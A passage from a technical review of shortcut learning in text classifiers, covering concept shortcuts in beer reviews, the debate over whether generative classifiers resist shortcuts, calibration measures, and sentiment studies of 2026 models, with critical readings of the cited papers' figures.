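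Weaker links generally did less harm. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of a text, to measure how much "honestly" raised BERT's score for five stars. The word contributed 1.58 at full strength and 0.53 at $\lambda = 0.8$. Every five-star review contained the word at full strength, but a fifth lacked it at 0.8, which gave BERT counterexamples.

None of three methods designed to resist shortcuts worked against every kind. One of them, A2R, selects the sentences that seem relevant before it classifies a text. Its F1 fell by only 0.004 when the shortcut was a separate sentence about a country or city in Yelp reviews. When the shortcut was an author's style, which affects every sentence, its F1 fell by 0.362, more than BERT's drop of 0.271.

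### Concept shortcuts in beer reviews

The beer reviews come closest to the problem of product category or topic, because the attribute is a subject the reviewer discusses. The label was a four-level rating of the palate, meaning how the beer feels in the mouth. Zhou and colleagues joined each passage about the palate to a passage about something else.

In one version, the added passage gave a random opinion about either aroma or appearance. The chance that it was about aroma rose from 0% at the lowest palate rating to 100% at the highest. In the other version, the passage was always about aroma, and its rating always matched the palate rating. In the reversed test, the aroma and palate ratings always differed.

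| Model | F1 when the subject went with the rating → reversed | F1 when the aroma opinion matched → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 → 0.658 | 0.905 → 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.739 → 0.729 | 0.797 → 0.772 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.779 → 0.759 | 0.788 → 0.699 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 → 0.702 | 0.667 → 0.441 |

If the four ratings were equally common, a classifier that used only whether the added passage was about aroma could be right half the time on the usual test and would always be wrong on the reversed one. BERT lost less accuracy than that, which shows that it relied mainly on the palate passage. The Llama models lost almost none, which is encouraging for anyone worried about product category as a shortcut.

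However, that result may not carry over to other reviews. In the study of shoe, film and restaurant reviews, one-sided reviews biased a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in much the same way as they biased DistilBERT.

The losses with matching opinions are harder to interpret. The aroma and palate opinions always agreed in BERT's training data, so a classifier could have fitted the labels equally well using either passage. BERT still gave the correct palate rating for 69.5% of the reviews in which the opinions disagreed. A few training reviews with a pleasant aroma and an unpleasant palate would have made it clear that the label recorded the palate opinion.

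### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Some researchers have looked for protection in a different kind of classifier. A discriminative classifier estimates $P(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$ directly, as logistic regression and BERT do. A generative classifier estimates $P(\text{text}, \text{label})$, usually by learning how probable each text is under each label. It then chooses the label for which

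$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{label})\,P(\text{label})$$

is largest. With a model like GPT-2, a developer puts the label before the text in training. To classify a new review, the developer runs the model once with "positive" in front and once with "negative", and checks which label makes the review's words more probable.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classification reduces shortcut use. Once a discriminative classifier can label most training examples confidently from a shortcut, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to predict every word, so it must also learn the genuine evidence. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on online comments, the learning signal from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the discriminative model but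 stayed strong in the generative one.

But a generative classifier can learn the genuine evidence without relying on it. In the invented review collection, the probability that a review is about a book and contains an approving word is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 among positive reviews and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 among negative ones. The ratio is 36 to 1, exactly the odds that a perfect discriminative classifier would give. Both classifiers would follow the category whenever it disagreed with the sentiment cue. Any difference between the two approaches must come from limited data or from the way each model falls short of a perfect fit.

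Li and colleagues found the same dependence on the data in an artificial task. When the genuine feature was very precise, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples. When they made the genuine feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently, which in the invented reviews is the category.

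### Conflicting results on generative text classifiers

In the ICML workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) dispute the argument. They point out that most of the evidence comes from images and that many comparisons also changed the network's design.

A discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440 were trained on the same artificial data, in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The networks were deliberately similar, with two layers of 128 units each and the same training procedure. The discriminative network had higher accuracy at every training set size, both overall and for the group it handled worst. The result was similar with two small transformers that shared a design but differed in their objective and in which features each position could use.

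This is a fair test of these networks, but not of generative classification in general. The generative networks modeled each feature with a single bell curve, given the label and the features before it. The misleading feature came from a mixture of two bell curves, one for the 90% of cases that followed the link and another for the 10% that broke it, so the networks couldn't represent the data exactly.

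The experiments on real text compared BERT with GPT-2, so they didn't hold the architecture constant. In one, Kasa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, and linked slang to positive reviews in training. With a 90% link, accuracy on the worst combination of style and verdict was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2. They report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which probably comes from reviews that kept the training link. It can't come from the same test if they assigned the styles at random, as they describe, because each combination would then make up about a quarter of the reviews, and a classifier that failed on one could be right at most about 75% of the time.

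Both papers also used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which toxicity is linked to mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. "Worst group" in the table means the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and group mentioned. The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for their 120-million-parameter models.

| Study | Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
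|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Same network, label after the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Same network, generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | BERT | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, label after the text | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, generative | 90.0% | 36.7% |

When the label comes after the text, the model learns to predict the words and then the label, so it can classify in a single pass. Kasa and colleagues call this "pseudo-generative" and suggest that it often reduces reliance on shortcuts, but Li and colleagues found that putting the label last made no difference. Moving the label to the front raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points in one study and lowered it by 17 in the other. Each study used the same type of network for both label positions.

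The results may conflict partly because some classifiers label comments toxic more readily than others. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Its F1 also matches that of a program that labels every comment "not toxic", so it probably hadn't learned either the task or a shortcut. Their larger generative model was only slightly more accurate overall. Li and colleagues' generative classifier lost almost 12 points of overall accuracy, which could mean that it labeled many more comments toxic. That would improve its accuracy on toxic comments about minority groups even if it relied on the same evidence. A better comparison would adjust each classifier's threshold until all had the same overall accuracy.

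Current evidence doesn't justify choosing a generative classifier expecting it to ignore shortcuts. Li and colleagues found a possible benefit on CivilComments, but with considerably lower ordinary accuracy.

### Calibration and shortcuts

Developers sometimes judge a classifier by its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group $B_m$ with the share of correct answers:

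$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A shortcut can be perfectly calibrated. If the category rule assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error on the original review collection is 0. The error rises to 0.4 if category and verdict become unrelated, and to 0.8 if the link reverses. A developer would see no sign of this problem in the original collection.

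In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) looked for low calibration error combined with reliance on shortcuts in five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if any of the three words that most influenced it was also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a news-topic task, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, and 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition. On a grammar task, calibration errors were higher, at 0.11 to 0.22, but only 51% to 67% of predictions relied on shortcuts.

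Bihani and Rayz's definition of a shortcut is too broad to show that these models depended on confounding attributes. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive label and "President" as a shortcut to world news. Most such words are legitimate evidence, and Bihani and Rayz didn't test what happens when the link between these words and the label changes. Their results do show that a model can have low calibration error and still rely heavily on a few typical words.

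Some of their figures for two-class tasks also look wrong. DeBERTa had an F1 of about 95% on film reviews but a calibration error of 0.47. With two classes, a model's confidence in its answer can't be below 50%, so an error that large would mean DeBERTa was almost undecided about nearly every review. More likely, they used the probability of "positive" as the confidence even when the model answered "negative". This makes their broader claim, that better calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, hard to trust.

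Matton and colleagues' tests with the link reversed give clearer evidence that a change in the link can ruin calibration. After fine-tuning on linked data, calibration error was 0.51 for occupation and 0.89 for maths grading. Averaging over edited texts with equal weights reduced both errors to about 0.15.

Equal weights can rank examples correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. In the invented collection, they have the same fault as back-door adjustment, giving reviews with an approving word a 64% chance of being positive when 80% of them are. Since 74% of these reviews are about books, the right weights for the predictions on the book and kitchenware versions are 0.74 and 0.26:

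$$0.74 \times 0.973 + 0.26 \times 0.308 = 0.80.$$

Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each edited text. For occupation, the estimated weights gave a calibration error of 0.05 when the model was fine-tuned on all the words of the texts, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. When the model was fine-tuned on only the labels, the estimated weights did worse than equal ones, with an error of 0.23 compared with 0.15.

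The method doesn't require retraining, but someone has to know the confounding attribute and be able to change it. Changing the gender in a biography mostly means replacing names and pronouns, but turning a review of a saucepan into an equally enthusiastic review of a novel would be much harder.

### Sentiment tests from 2026

Much of this evidence comes from old models. The 2024 benchmark tested style and concept shortcuts in BERT, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The calibration study used BERT and other models from the same period, and the comparisons of generative and discriminative text classifiers used networks with at most about 140 million parameters. These results can't show how strongly a leading model of 2026 would pick up the same links. Matton and colleagues' tests are more recent, but their newest models, from the Gemma 3 family, date from 2025, and neither task involved sentiment, satire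 or emotion.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did examine sentiment, but again with BERT and RoBERTa. Its program uses a language model to generate candidate surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes each as a short test in code. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits them out of texts and checks whether the classifier's predictions change.

When judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, BERT used nine of the ten patterns that the program tested, and RoBERTa used six. On two collections of film reviews, the program found no patterns that the classifiers used. This supports the view that ordinary positive or negative reviews offer few shortcuts. However, a short test in code would probably miss an attribute that thousands of words can indicate, such as mentions of music, which biased DistilBERT in one of these collections.

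*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without labelled examples. The models classified 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, half of them positive, with accuracies between 95.4% and 96.8%. In French, all three correctly classified 99.2% of the negative reviews but only 92% to 94% of the positive ones. Most of the positive reviews they misclassified contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème".

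Rajiv and colleagues didn't test for category shortcuts, since they neither linked any attribute to the verdict nor compared product categories. But the models made errors on fewer than 5 in 100 of these reviews, so a shortcut can't have caused more errors than that. A collection with many complaints about products that people usually praise would be a harder test.
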